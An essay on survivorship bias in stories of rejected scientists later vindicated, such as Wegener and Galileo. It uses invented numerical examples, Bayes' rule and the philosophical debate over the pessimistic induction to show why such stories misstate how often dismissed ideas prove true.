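# Survivorship Bias in Stories of Vindicated Scientific Outsiders

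## Stories of vindicated outsiders and the cases they leave out

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that remained visible. In the history of science, it arises when people argue from the careers of scientists who were dismissed in their own time and honoured later. Many of these stories are broadly true. But few people write biographies of dismissed scientists who were wrong, so the stories alone are poor evidence of how often dismissals are mistaken.

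Alfred Wegener is a familiar example. In 1912 the 32-year-old German meteorologist published two articles arguing that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He cited the fit between the coasts of South America and Africa, and matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the theory because they held that continents and oceans were permanent features of the Earth. Wegener froze to death in Greenland in 1930. According to *Historical perspective*, by the United States Geological Survey (USGS), exploration of the ocean floor later revived interest in his idea and led to the theory of plate tectonics, in which the Earth's outer layer consists of moving slabs of rock. Geologists had reached a consensus on that theory by the late 1960s, according to the American Physical Society (APS).

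The novelist Michael Crichton (2003) drew a common conclusion from this story in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He listed Wegener with Ignaz Semmelweis, who fought childbed fever with hospital hygiene, and Joseph Goldberger, who traced the disease pellagra to diet, and concluded that the record of scientific consensus is "nothing to be proud of". Crichton added that he could multiply such examples endlessly. Perhaps he could, but a longer list of the same kind would still include only cases in which the specialists turned out to be wrong.

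Crichton draws a conclusion about how far to trust specialists. Some people go further and argue that being ridiculed or suppressed, as Galileo was, is a sign of being right, an argument known as the appeal to Galileo. Both arguments depend on how many other ideas the same specialists rejected and what became of those ideas, and no list of vindications includes that information.

### The pictures at Samothrace

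The objection is about two thousand years old. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, a priest named Cotta attacks the Stoic belief that the gods look after human affairs. He tells how Diagoras, known as the atheist, was on the island of Samothrace when a friend showed him pictures of people who had survived dangerous storms. The friend said they showed how many people the gods had saved in answer to their prayers. Diagoras replied that he could see those who were saved, "but where are those painted who were shipwrecked?" (C. D. Yonge's translation, Project Gutenberg).

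The friend could go wrong without anyone hiding anything, because drowned sailors do not commission pictures. If everyone aboard prays in a storm, survivors' pictures will fill the walls whether or not the prayers have any effect. A visitor who counts the pictures learns only that some people who prayed lived.

Cotta then tells a second, less often quoted story about Diagoras. Diagoras was at sea in a storm, and the frightened sailors told him that they deserved it for letting an atheist aboard. He pointed to other ships in the same trouble and asked whether they also had a Diagoras on board. The missing fact this time is the fate of ships without an atheist. To find out whether prayer helps, an observer needs to know how many people prayed and lived, prayed and drowned, lived without praying, and drowned without praying, but the pictures supply only part of the first count.

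Sendhil Mullainathan, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, gives a modern definition of survivorship bias in the Scientific American interview *The Perils of "Survivorship Bias"*. He says the error comes from looking at the data we have while ignoring the selection process that produced them. His example is an old swindle in which a man sends random stock tips to 10,000 people, half of whom receive a tip that comes true. He then writes again only to that half, and repeats the process. After four rounds, 625 people have seen him be right every time and have seemingly excellent evidence of his skill. Their evidence is accurate, but it misleads them because they never hear from the other 9,375 people, who each received a wrong tip.

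A single case can still refute a universal claim. Cotta cites several cases of his own, including Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, who plundered a temple, sailed away with a fair wind, joked about it and eventually died in his bed. One such man is nearly enough for Cotta's purpose, because a temple-robber who goes unpunished refutes the claim that the gods always punish impiety. Wegener's story likewise refutes the claim that specialists never reject a true theory, but it doesn't show how often they do.

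### Rates, classes and fates

The missing number is a *base rate*, the share of a defined group in which an outcome occurs, before anything is known about the individual case. Farnam Street's popular essay *Survivorship Bias* uses the example of roulette, where a player can expect to win one game in 38, or 2.63%. The defined group is called the *reference class*, which in this example is all the spins of the wheel.

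The right comparison class is obvious for roulette but rarely for a theory. Wegener's theory belongs with all the theories that geologists rejected in the 1920s, with theories about the Earth by people trained in another science, and with the much smaller class of rejected theories that had several independent lines of evidence behind them. The share that proved right could differ a great deal between these classes. A defender of an unpopular idea will naturally prefer the class that contains Wegener and few cranks, and sometimes that is fair. But the defender has to define the class by features that people could see at the time, because otherwise "theories like Wegener's" comes to mean theories that turned out to be true.

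An *outsider* is someone without standing in the field whose claim they dispute, while an *insider* is a dissenter who has that standing. Wegener was an outsider to geology. He had a doctorate in planetary astronomy and worked on the weather, and according to USGS's *Alfred Lothar Wegener*, most leading geologists saw him as a "mere meteorologist" meddling in their subject. Alexander Du Toit, one of Wegener's staunchest supporters, was an insider, a professor of geology at Witwatersrand University in South Africa. Retellings that pit one outsider against a whole profession tend to leave out people like Du Toit and the fact that some specialists could see merit in the idea from the start.

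Specialists *reject* a claim when they consider it and judge it wrong, as geologists did with continental drift. They *neglect* a claim when they hardly consider it. Biologists neglected the rules of heredity that Gregor Mendel formulated in 1866 until others rediscovered them about three decades later. Lists of wronged geniuses often include both kinds of case, but rejection is evidence of how well specialists judge claims, while neglect mainly shows what they had time to read or how widely a result circulated.

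*Revival* is the return of an abandoned idea to active research by specialists, whether or not it proves right. Continental drift was revived when researchers returned to it because of new data from the sea floor. *Vindication* is the later acceptance, based on evidence, of the central claim that was rejected. For drift, this came with the consensus of the late 1960s. An idea can be revived without being vindicated, because specialists may test it properly and drop it again.

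Under that definition, whether an outsider was vindicated depends on which claim is treated as the "central claim". Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Discovery of Plate Tectonics* points out that Wegener was right that the continents had moved but wrong about how fast they moved and what drove them. He supposed that continents plough through the ocean floor. The English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that solid rock would break up if it did so, and USGS judges that Jeffreys was correct. Someone who took the ploughing as the central claim would have to count Wegener as rightly rejected. Most people reasonably take the movement itself as central, but any count of vindications involves many such choices, and more generous choices produce a higher count.

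### Four kinds of idea, and the two that go missing

An idea is true or false, and at a given date specialists have accepted or rejected it, which gives four combinations. This scheme leaves out ideas that specialists neglected, such as Mendel's before they were rediscovered.

| | Specialists accept it | Specialists reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Plate tectonics since the late 1960s | Continental drift in Wegener's lifetime |
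| **False** | The permanence of continents and oceans, in Wegener's lifetime | N-rays, polywater, phlogiston and cold fusion today |

The famous stories are all about true ideas that specialists first rejected and later accepted. No one can tell an idea's story as a vindication until specialists accept it, so these stories leave out true ideas that are still rejected.

One group these stories leave out is the false ideas in the cell below. The four in the table are unusual because people still remember them. They drew enough attention, or were accepted for long enough, to appear in books about scientific error. Most wrong theories are forgotten. A referee rejects the paper, or a journal publishes it and nobody takes up the idea, and a generation later only a determined historian would find it. Leaving out these theories makes a rejected idea look more likely to be true than it is, by an amount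 that can be calculated.

The other missing group is true ideas that specialists rejected and that never recovered. In *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb (2020) argues that selection also lies behind the hopeful lesson people often draw from Wegener and Mendel, that truth prevails in the end. We know about the true ideas that barely made it, he reasons, and for each of those there must have been many whose value nobody recognised. He compares them to ants in a kitchen, where anyone who sees one can assume there are more out of sight.

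Loeb is right that true ideas can be lost for good and that success stories cannot show how many. But his "many" is a guess. One ant is good evidence of others because people know from experience how ants live. Nobody has comparable experience of how many true ideas are lost for each one that is eventually vindicated, and that ratio is what is in dispute.

His examples from the arts probably make the loss look larger than it is in science. Franz Kafka asked a friend to burn his manuscripts, and if the friend had obeyed, nobody else would have written those books. Heredity works the same way whoever studies it, so Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns could rediscover Mendel's rules. A scientist can lose the credit, and an idea can go unused for thirty years, without the idea being lost for good. It is hard to judge how often lost ideas are rediscovered, because rediscovery is also how we come to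 notice them.

John James Waterston's work on gases shows that a correct idea can come close to being lost. In 1845 he submitted a paper to the Royal Society in London that explained the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. One referee, the astronomer John William Lubbock, called it "nothing but nonsense", according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews. Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell successfully put forward essentially the same theory in the 1850s. The Society printed a brief abstract of Waterston's paper that gave "no adequate idea of the scope of the memoir", a phrase from the eventual publication quoted in the archive record of Lubbock's report. Waterston also sent a paper on the theory, *On the physics of media*, to the astronomer John Herschel. Herschel wrote a reply but could not post it because Waterston had given only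 "London" as his address, according to the archive record of that copy. The full paper appeared in 1892, 47 years after Waterston submitted it and after his death. *Every cloud* (Bushell, 2023) investigates the delay for the Royal Society.

Waterston's case partly supports Loeb. Competent referees rejected a largely correct theory, and the manuscript had almost no influence for decades. But other people developed the theory anyway within about fifteen years, and their success allowed a later reader of the archive to recognise what Waterston had done. If nobody else had developed it, his paper might still be unrecognised. Historians tend to look for forgotten forerunners of theories that were later accepted, so they are less likely to find lost ideas that nobody else rediscovered.

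Mullainathan describes the same difficulty in medicine. A doctor who tests a patient for a heart attack learns whether the suspicion was right, but a doctor who thinks a heart attack unlikely and sends the patient home may never find out. He calls this almost the opposite of survivorship bias. A field that rejects an idea and stops working on it is in the second doctor's position, because the rejection ends the research that could have shown it was a mistake. Wegener's critics found out they were wrong only because oceanographers later mapped the sea floor.

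Omitting forgotten false ideas therefore makes rejected ideas look better than they are, while omitting lost true ones makes them look worse. The false ones are probably far more numerous, since a theory can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right, but this presumption would need checking. To find out how many rejected ideas return and how many are right, researchers would need a list of rejected ideas compiled without knowledge of how they turned out. They would also need to follow those ideas for a long time, since a count taken twenty years after publication would have recorded both Wegener and Mendel as failures. Finally, they would need some test of truth other than the field's own change of mind.

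## How selection distorts the apparent odds of vindication

Nobody has a complete list of the ideas that scientists have rejected, but an example with made-up numbers can show how far the famous stories might mislead. In this example, specialists have rejected 10,000 ideas, of which 100 are true and 9,900 are false. Researchers later vindicate 50 of the true ideas by convincing the field, but the other 50 remain rejected.

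Writers then choose which cases to tell. A revived true idea becomes a well-known story with probability 0.8, while a false idea does so with probability 0.001, because most wrong theories are dull to read about. A true idea that nobody revived could appear only as a supposed failure, which would be so rare that we can ignore it here.

Someone who reads all the well-known stories will meet 40 vindications (50 × 0.8) and about 10 failures (9,900 × 0.001). About 80% of the stories are therefore vindications, although specialists came to accept only 50 of the 10,000 ideas, or 0.5%. A reader who judges the chance of vindication from these stories will overestimate it by a factor of about 160, even if every story is accurate. The ten failures do little to correct this impression because they are only about 0.1% of all the failures, while the stories include 80% of the vindications.

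### Changing the numbers

The 80% depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. The table keeps the total at 10,000 rejected ideas and changes the other inputs.

| Change to the invented example | Stories of vindication | Stories of failure | Vindications as a share of stories | Vindications as a share of rejected ideas | True ideas as a share of rejected ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.5% | 1% |
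| False ideas become stories ten times as often | 40 | 99 | 29% | 0.5% | 1% |
| False ideas become stories a tenth as often | 40 | 1 | 98% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 ideas are true and researchers revive 500 | 400 | 9 | 98% | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 ideas are true and researchers revive 50 | 40 | 9 | 82% | 0.5% | 10% |

With no change in the science, the share of stories that end in vindication drops from 80% to 29% if writers become more interested in failures, and rises to 98% if they lose interest in them. The share also rises to 98% if there are ten times as many true ideas and researchers still revive half of them, but in that case specialists change their minds ten times as often. A reader could distinguish the two 98% cases by comparing the number of stories with the number of rejected ideas, but readers don't know how many ideas were rejected.

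Whatever the exact numbers, if writers are more likely to cover a vindicated idea than a failed one, vindications will be more common in the stories than among the ideas themselves. The size of the difference depends on how strong that preference is, which readers can't work out from the stories alone.

### The true ideas nobody revived

The same example can also lead to the opposite error. A historian who traced all 10,000 ideas would find 50 vindications and might conclude that 0.5% of the rejections were mistakes. The real figure is 1%, because another 50 true ideas remain rejected. If the field was right to accept the first 50, the observed rate is a lower bound on the rate of wrongful rejection.

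A count of vindications can't rule out that many more true ideas were rejected and never revived. If 1,000 of 10,000 rejected ideas were true and researchers revived only 50, a historian would count 50 vindications, even though 10% of the rejections were mistakes.

Selection can still distort the odds if results from the ideas that specialists retested are applied to the rest. Mullainathan describes a similar problem in his Scientific American interview. People who had been in car accidents appeared more likely to have cancer because hospitals scan accident victims and find tumours that would have gone unnoticed in other people.

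Specialists also don't choose at random which ideas to test again. Suppose researchers in the original example had revived 450 false ideas that looked promising along with the 50 true ones. Then 10% of the revived ideas would be true, compared with about 0.5% of the 9,500 that were never revived. Applying the 10% rate to an idea that nobody has wanted to revive would overstate its chance of being true almost twentyfold.

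### When ridicule counts in favour of a claim

The appeal to Galileo treats ridicule as a sign of truth. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, shows how much a sign should change anyone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and in this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

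The *likelihood ratio* is how much more often the sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false. In symbols, with T for "the claim is true", F for "the claim is false" and R for "people ridicule it":

P(T | R) / P(F | R) = [P(T) / P(F)] × [P(R | T) / P(R | F)]

If people ridicule half of the true ideas in the invented example and 90% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio lowers the probability that an idea is true from 1% to about 0.56%. Counting ideas gives the same answer. People ridicule 50 of the 100 true ideas (not necessarily the 50 that researchers revive) and 8,910 of the 9,900 false ones, so 50 of the 8,960 ridiculed ideas are true. Of the 1,040 ideas that escape ridicule, 50 are true, or 4.8%. A rejected idea picked at random is therefore much more likely to be true if nobody ridiculed it.

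Ridicule counts in favour of a claim only if people ridicule true claims more often than false ones. If they ridicule both equally often, the probability that the claim is true stays at 1%. If they ridicule 90% of true claims and half of false ones, it rises to 1.8%. The starting probability affects the size of the change but not its direction. Someone who begins at 20% and accepts the original rates of ridicule should end at about 12%.

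Ridicule is weak evidence that a claim is true if people also ridicule most false claims. If they ridicule every true claim and 90% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1 / 0.9, which raises a 1% probability of truth to about 1.1%. Ridicule could be strong evidence of truth only in a field that seldom ridicules false ideas.

Stories of vindication are a poor guide to the likelihood ratio, which compares how often correct claims are ridiculed with how often false ones are. The stories may show that colleagues ridiculed many of the scientists who turned out to be right, but they probably inflate that rate, since ridicule makes a vindication a better story. They also leave out the rate for false claims, most of which nobody tells stories about.

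In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) has the impression that crackpots meet violent opposition from specialists, while the dissenters he respects meet something closer to boredom. Evolutionary biologists write whole books against creationism, but he sees few developmental psychologists shouting down Judith Rich Harris, who argued that parenting style matters less than people think. That pattern would put the likelihood ratio for hostility below 1. It is weak evidence, though, because Alexander chose the examples and doesn't claim that all the dissenters he respects are right. He also offers a counterexample, the crank behind a theory called Time Cube, whom astronomers ignore.

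### Which rejected ideas to count

The calculation started from 1% because 100 of the 10,000 rejected ideas were true, but "rejected ideas" is only one possible reference class. Suppose specialists rejected 4,000 of the 10,000 after a failed test, and 10 of those are true. The base rate in that class is 0.25%. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 10,000 came from trained specialists, and 40 of those are true. The base rate for ideas from trained specialists is then 4%.

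An idea from a trained specialist that failed a test belongs to all of these classes. Its chance of being true could be 1%, 0.25% or 4%, and each figure is correct for the class it describes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it matters here because the highest figure is sixteen times the lowest. A defender and a critic of the idea can give very different odds without misstating anything, if the defender cites the specialist's training and the critic cites the failed test.

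The class that combines both features is a better starting point because it uses more of the available information. Suppose it contains 300 ideas, 6 of them true, for a rate of 2%. Nobody could work out that rate from the rates for the wider classes, so someone would have to count this class separately. The idea also belongs to a particular field and decade, and it failed a particular kind of test. Each added detail makes the class more relevant but smaller, until it contains only the idea itself and gives no usable rate. Even with 300 members, misjudging two of the six true ideas would change the rate by a third.

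In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996) criticised an article on base rates for paying too little attention to how a base rate's precision interacts with information about the reference class, and to the possibility that a probability judgment may be indeterminate. For a rejected idea, a range is often the most anyone can honestly give. If the range is 0.25% to 4%, the idea is probably false whichever reference class people choose, but they could still reasonably disagree about whether to pay for another test.

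### Successful theories that turned out to be false

Some signs would be much more useful than ridicule, such as a surprising prediction that came out right. If 80% of the true ideas in the invented example made such a prediction, and only 1% of the false ones did, the likelihood ratio would be 80. A correct surprising prediction would then raise an idea's probability of being true from 1% to about 45%. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether this kind of success really is a good sign of truth, and both sides have argued from lists of remembered cases.

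Scientific realists hold that well-established theories are at least approximately true, including what they claim about things nobody can observe. Their best-known argument, the no-miracles argument, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true.

The philosopher Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) with a list of twelve once-successful theories that relied on things that, as far as we can tell, do not exist. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. The optical ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, is perhaps his most awkward case for realists, because Augustin Fresnel's ether theory correctly made the surprising prediction that there would be a bright spot at the centre of a circular disc's shadow.

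Laudan thought he could extend the list "ad nauseam", much as Crichton thought he could keep listing the errors of consensus. Laudan also guessed that for every highly successful past theory that we still think describes real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones that we now think do not. Many philosophers infer from such a record that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction.

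Laudan also gives examples of ideas that did badly before they were vindicated. He describes Wegener's theory as "strikingly unsuccessful" for about thirty years, and points out that most chemists abandoned atomic theory in the eighteenth century because it worked so badly. Meanwhile, geologists who believed in fixed continents did successful work from about 1920 to 1960. A failed test can lower the odds that a theory is right without ruling it out, because the theory may be right about its central claim but wrong about enough details to fail.

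Realists have usually responded to the pessimistic induction by disputing the historical evidence. Some argue, for example, that the parts of an old theory that made it successful survive in its successors. Peter Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objected instead that the induction ignores base rates, so it fails even if the history is right. He compared a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test. Even if the test has a low rate of false positives, most people who test positive may be healthy if the disease is rare. Likewise, most successful theories could be false at a time when true theories were scarce, even if success was a reliable sign of truth.

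P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 test positive, and only one of them is ill, so a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The test is still useful because doctors can save money by giving a better, more expensive test only to those 51 people. Infected people will also develop symptoms in time, which gives doctors an independent check. Magnus and Callender point out that true theories have no equivalent of symptoms.

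Suppose again that 5% of false theories are successful, along with all true ones. If past theories included 120 false ones for every true one, there would be six successful false theories for each successful true one, which was Laudan's guess. But if half of today's theories are true, about 95% of the successful ones are true. People who took success as a sign of truth would then have been wrong most of the time in the past but would seldom be wrong now, even though the sign is equally reliable in both cases. Laudan's record can't show whether true theories are that common today.

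Magnus and Callender, like Colin Howson before them, make the same complaint about the no-miracles argument. Realists can't defend it by checking how many of today's accepted theories are successful, because scientists accepted those theories partly for their success, which makes them survivors too. If realists have an independent way of knowing how many current theories are true, they don't need the no-miracles argument, and without one the argument assumes what they are trying to prove.

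### Whether anyone can count theories

*On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi, 2005) defends Laudan against Lewis. Saatsi reads Laudan as using his cases to show that a theory's success doesn't justify the realist's inference to its truth, not to estimate how many current theories are false. Lewis can answer that success may still be a reliable sign of truth if a great many theories were both false and unsuccessful. Saatsi replies that he can make no sense of such a class. It could include only proposals by eminent scientists, or everything in the journals, and each choice would give success a different rate of false positives as a test of truth. He also thinks it odd that the case for realism should depend on how many bad theories people happened to produce.

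His objection to counting is good, and it also applies to the 10,000 ideas in the invented example, because someone would have to decide whether a letter from an amateur to a professor counts as a rejected idea. But the number of bad theories does matter. If enough people propose theories, a few false ones will make good predictions by luck, like the random stock tips that kept coming true. Saatsi concedes something close to this when he allows that enough failed attempts could explain the success of science without a miracle.

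Even a short list of theories can be hard to count. Laudan's original list has twelve entries, while the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* has thirteen, because it adds an ether meant to explain gravity. Laudan lists the optical and electromagnetic ethers separately, but someone else might call them versions of one theory. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories Newtonian mechanics should count as, given how much it changed over time and varied between physicists, and they doubt there is any neutral way to decide.

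Moti Mizrahi tried to replace chosen examples with a random sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. Random sampling reduces the influence of Mizrahi's preferences, but it can't correct for theories missing from his sources. People tend to keep mentioning the theories they still use, so the sources probably contain too few abandoned ones. His figures also measure current acceptance, and the two sides disagree about whether acceptance shows truth.

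Other philosophers reject the base-rate objection or limit its scope. In *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019), Michael Devitt denies that realists have made the mistake. A common defence is that the no-miracles argument is about the best explanation of success and doesn't involve probabilities. Critics answer that anti-realists already doubt whether the best explanation is likely to be true. Classical statistics, which doesn't assign prior probabilities to hypotheses, has also been accused of the fallacy. Corey Dethier reviews this charge in *Who’s Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* and concludes that the positive case for the classical approach is no more decisive than the case against it.

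In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, Sherri Roush argues that pessimists have to show that the unreliability of past scientists is relevant to the reliability of present ones. Similarly, anyone who applies a base rate from nineteenth-century geology to a modern dispute has to show that the two cases are comparable. If the methods for catching errors have changed, the old rate may be too high or too low.

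These problems are worst for claims about science as a whole. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* argues that if any pessimistic conclusions from the history of science are promising, they are local ones, such as conclusions about the reliability of medical research. Magnus and Callender similarly recommend arguments about particular cases, where scientists can often find the relevant base rates independently. For rejected ideas, that means starting with a group whose members can be listed, such as the manuscripts one journal rejected in a given year. People could check the vindication rate for such a group, although they could infer little from it about Wegener.

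## The appeal to Galileo by marginal theorists

People who defend a rejected idea by pointing to Galileo are generalizing from a single case, which they chose because he was right.

In June 1988 the astrologer Élisabeth Teissier debated the astronomer Dominique Ballereau on French television. She compared him with Lord Kelvin, who she said had declared flight impossible. When Ballereau objected that the two cases had nothing in common, she answered, "and Galileo then?" The French linguist Marianne Doury studied about thirty televised debates on astrology, homeopathy and similar subjects, and found that defenders of these practices often argued this way. The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"*, assessed her work and added examples from other disputes.

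Logically Fallacious' *Galileo Fallacy* sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. People ridiculed or suppressed Galileo's claim that the Earth moves.
2. His claim was true.
3. People ridicule or suppress my claim.
4. Therefore my claim is true, or at least deserves more belief.

All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Two people with incompatible theories of gravity could each put their own theory into the third line, and if the argument worked, both theories would be true. Even the weaker conclusion needs another premise, that people ridicule true claims more often than false ones, and one case can't support that. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown", a line quoted in Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012).

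Finocchiaro thinks this objection often misses what people mean. Hardly anyone offers unpopularity as the only reason to believe something. People who invoke Galileo are usually drawing an analogy with his trial, and they mention other similarities, such as opponents with religious or financial motives. Critics should therefore examine the analogy. Those who reply with a list of discoveries that turned out to be false are offering a rival analogy, and both sides then have to ask which past case the new claim resembles more.

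Doury thought the appeal to Galileo had an advantage because no failed discoverer is as famous. Finocchiaro disagrees, arguing that it is harder to resemble someone so exceptional. He is probably right about how people use the argument, but the similarities they usually cite do little to support it. A person with a false theory can also have hostile critics with bad motives. The comparison would be much stronger if the new claim, like Galileo's claim that Jupiter has moons, rested on observations that other people could repeat.

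### When specialists have not looked

Doury also distinguishes a strong conclusion, that the disputed claim is true, from a moderate one, that critics should suspend judgment. The moderate conclusion is easier to defend. On this view, ridicule shows only that specialists have not examined a claim, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether it is true. Richard Carrier, who argues that Jesus probably never existed, takes a similar position in a passage that a critic quotes on Patheos. He writes that a consensus has "zero argumentative value" if its members have not examined the strongest case against it.

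Carrier has a point that specialists' dismissal should hardly count against a claim they haven't examined. If a thousand of them dismiss it because they heard from one colleague that it was silly, their opinions provide little more evidence than that colleague's. But discounting their dismissal only returns the claim to the odds it had before. If 2% of similar claims are true, an unexamined one still has about a 2% chance of being true.

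Ridicule is also poor evidence that specialists haven't examined a claim, because they can study it carefully and then make fun of it. Carrier's condition is too strict if it applies to every member of a consensus, because scientists accept most of what they know on the word of colleagues who checked it. A few competent checks can be enough if other people can inspect them. In *The Galileo Gambit*, the surgeon and blogger Orac quotes the sceptic Michael Shermer's further objection that scientists can't test every fantastic claim.

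The moderate argument can still justify asking for a test, and in one well-known case the dissenter got one. In 1988 the journal Nature published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and twelve co-authors. They took a substance that triggers an allergic reaction in blood cells and diluted it tenfold in water, usually 60 times in succession and sometimes 120. By Finocchiaro's estimate, about 24 dilutions would leave a single molecule in a litre. The team reported that the water still triggered the reaction, and suggested that the water had some memory of what it once contained.

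Referees had reviewed Benveniste's paper unfavourably. Nature's editor, John Maddox, later recalled that when he rejected it, Benveniste telephoned to protest that the journal was suppressing one of the century's greatest discoveries. Maddox couldn't remember whether Benveniste compared himself with Galileo during that call or on a later visit, but wished he had been more cautious. Giuliano Preparata, one of Benveniste's defenders, urged scientists to examine the test tubes and not to repeat the mistake of those who refused to look through Galileo's telescope.

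Maddox and his team visited the laboratory in July and watched the researchers repeat their results. When the team then concealed which samples the researchers were handling, the researchers could not reproduce the effect. Nature published the team's report and Benveniste's reply. Benveniste never accepted defeat and increasingly saw himself as a new Galileo. But specialists had examined his claim, so he could no longer use the moderate argument.

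### Galileo's position and his mistakes

Galileo was better connected than he is in the legend, and he was an insider by the time he publicly defended the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei* (2005), he became a lecturer in mathematics at Pisa in 1589 with help from Christoph Clavius, a professor at the Jesuits' Roman College. He took a chair at Padua three years later. After he named Jupiter's moons for the Medici, the ruling family of Tuscany, they made him Chief Mathematician and Philosopher to the Grand Duke.

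Other astronomers also confirmed Galileo's main observations about a year after he published them in March 1610. Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, praised the book. In Rome, Cardinal Robert Bellarmine asked Clavius and three other Jesuit mathematicians for a formal report, and all four signed a statement confirming the findings, according to a biography by the historian Stillman Drake, quoted in Graney's *Forgery in Science History* (2022). Coyne's *The Jesuits and Galileo* (2015) also describes Jesuits at the college confirming the observations while Aristotle's physics was collapsing.

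The Jesuits did hesitate to accept Galileo's discoveries. *I Am Now the Starry Messenger*, a study of their reaction, finds evidence that the Roman mathematicians were inclined to accept them but held back because of strict rules meant to keep their order united. Clavius held out longest against the idea that the Moon's surface was uneven, according to the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*.

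Confirming Galileo's observations didn't settle whether the Earth moves. Graney points out that some astronomers took Jupiter's moons as support for epicycles, the circles moving on circles in the older astronomy. The phases of Venus showed that Venus goes round the Sun, but the Earth could still have been at rest. Astronomers also misjudged the sizes of stars because they didn't understand the telescope's optics, and the mistaken sizes seemed to be strong evidence against Copernicus, who had put the Sun at the centre.

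The Church, not a body of astronomers, condemned Galileo. In 1616 a commission of the Inquisition judged the Copernican doctrine heretical, and Bellarmine warned Galileo not to defend it. Galileo returned to the subject in *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632). The Max Planck Society's *Defeated by the tides* notes that the Roman censor had initially authorised the book. The Inquisition nevertheless convicted Galileo in 1633 of "vehement suspicion of heresy", and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

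Critics of the appeal often answer that the Church, not other scientists, persecuted Galileo. That is a fair account of the trial, but Finocchiaro points out that some of Galileo's opponents were scientific peers who defended the older astronomy on their own judgment. He considers their opposition legitimate and even necessary.

Galileo's critics were also right about the tides, which he thought proved that the Earth moves. A point on the Earth's surface travels round the Earth's axis each day and round the Sun each year. These motions add together on one side of the Earth and partly cancel on the other. Galileo argued that each stretch of sea should therefore speed up and slow down once a day, and so slosh about in its basin. PBS's *Galileo's Big Mistake* explains the obvious problem with this theory, which is that it predicts one high tide a day when there are roughly two. Galileo blamed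 the difference on the depth and shape of sea basins, the wind and other local conditions.

In 1616 Galileo claimed that Lisbon had one high tide a day. According to the Vatican Observatory, he soon learned that it didn't. In 1630 a correspondent in Madrid told him of places outside the Atlantic that did have a single daily tide. When he used his theory of the tides again in 1632, he left out Lisbon and, for some reason, these places too. He also rejected the idea that the Moon causes the tides, because a pull with no physical connection to the sea seemed to him like magic.

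| Galileo's claim | Response | Verdict today |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter has moons | Astronomers in Rome confirmed it about a year later | Right |
| The Moon's surface is uneven | Clavius resisted it longer than the other discoveries | Right |
| The Earth goes round the Sun | Astronomers disagreed and the Church condemned it | Right |
| The Earth's motion causes the tides | Critics quickly raised doubts | Wrong |
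| Comets are closer than the Moon | Tycho Brahe had already shown that they are farther away | Wrong |

Five claims are too few to give a rate, but opposition clearly didn't distinguish Galileo's true ideas from his false ones, and the legend keeps only the true ones. According to *Galileo's Claim to Fame*, a study of the tidal argument, historians used to trace modern ideas backwards, so they ignored pioneers who failed. The same method would also leave out the failures of a pioneer who succeeded.

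### The Galileo Movement and Didier Raoult

The Galileo Movement is an Australian organisation that disputes the scientific consensus on global warming. Its founders, Case Smit and John Smeed, are retirees with business backgrounds in science and engineering. In a statement that Finocchiaro quotes, they say they first accepted politicians' claims about carbon dioxide, then investigated separately and found that some scientists' claims contradicted "observed facts". They compare these claims with the "settled science" of Galileo's peers, who thought the Sun went round the Earth, and add that "Galileo proved them wrong". Galileo's supposed proof was his theory of the tides, which did not prove that the Earth moves.

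The evidence on climate contradicted them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, concluded in 2021 that human influence had unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Scientists have studied the effect of carbon dioxide for decades, so the movement can't plausibly say that nobody has examined the question. Finocchiaro allows that politicians who interfere with reasoned dissent on climate would resemble the Inquisition, but scientists who criticise the dissenters' reasoning would not.

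Defenders of mainstream science appeal to Galileo too. In 2011 Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, defended his doubts about climate science by saying that "Galileo got outvoted for a spell". The website Skeptical Science replied that the comparison was backwards, because climate scientists follow evidence as Galileo did. This analogy is better, but only because the evidence for warming is good, and readers would have to check that evidence whichever side mentioned Galileo.

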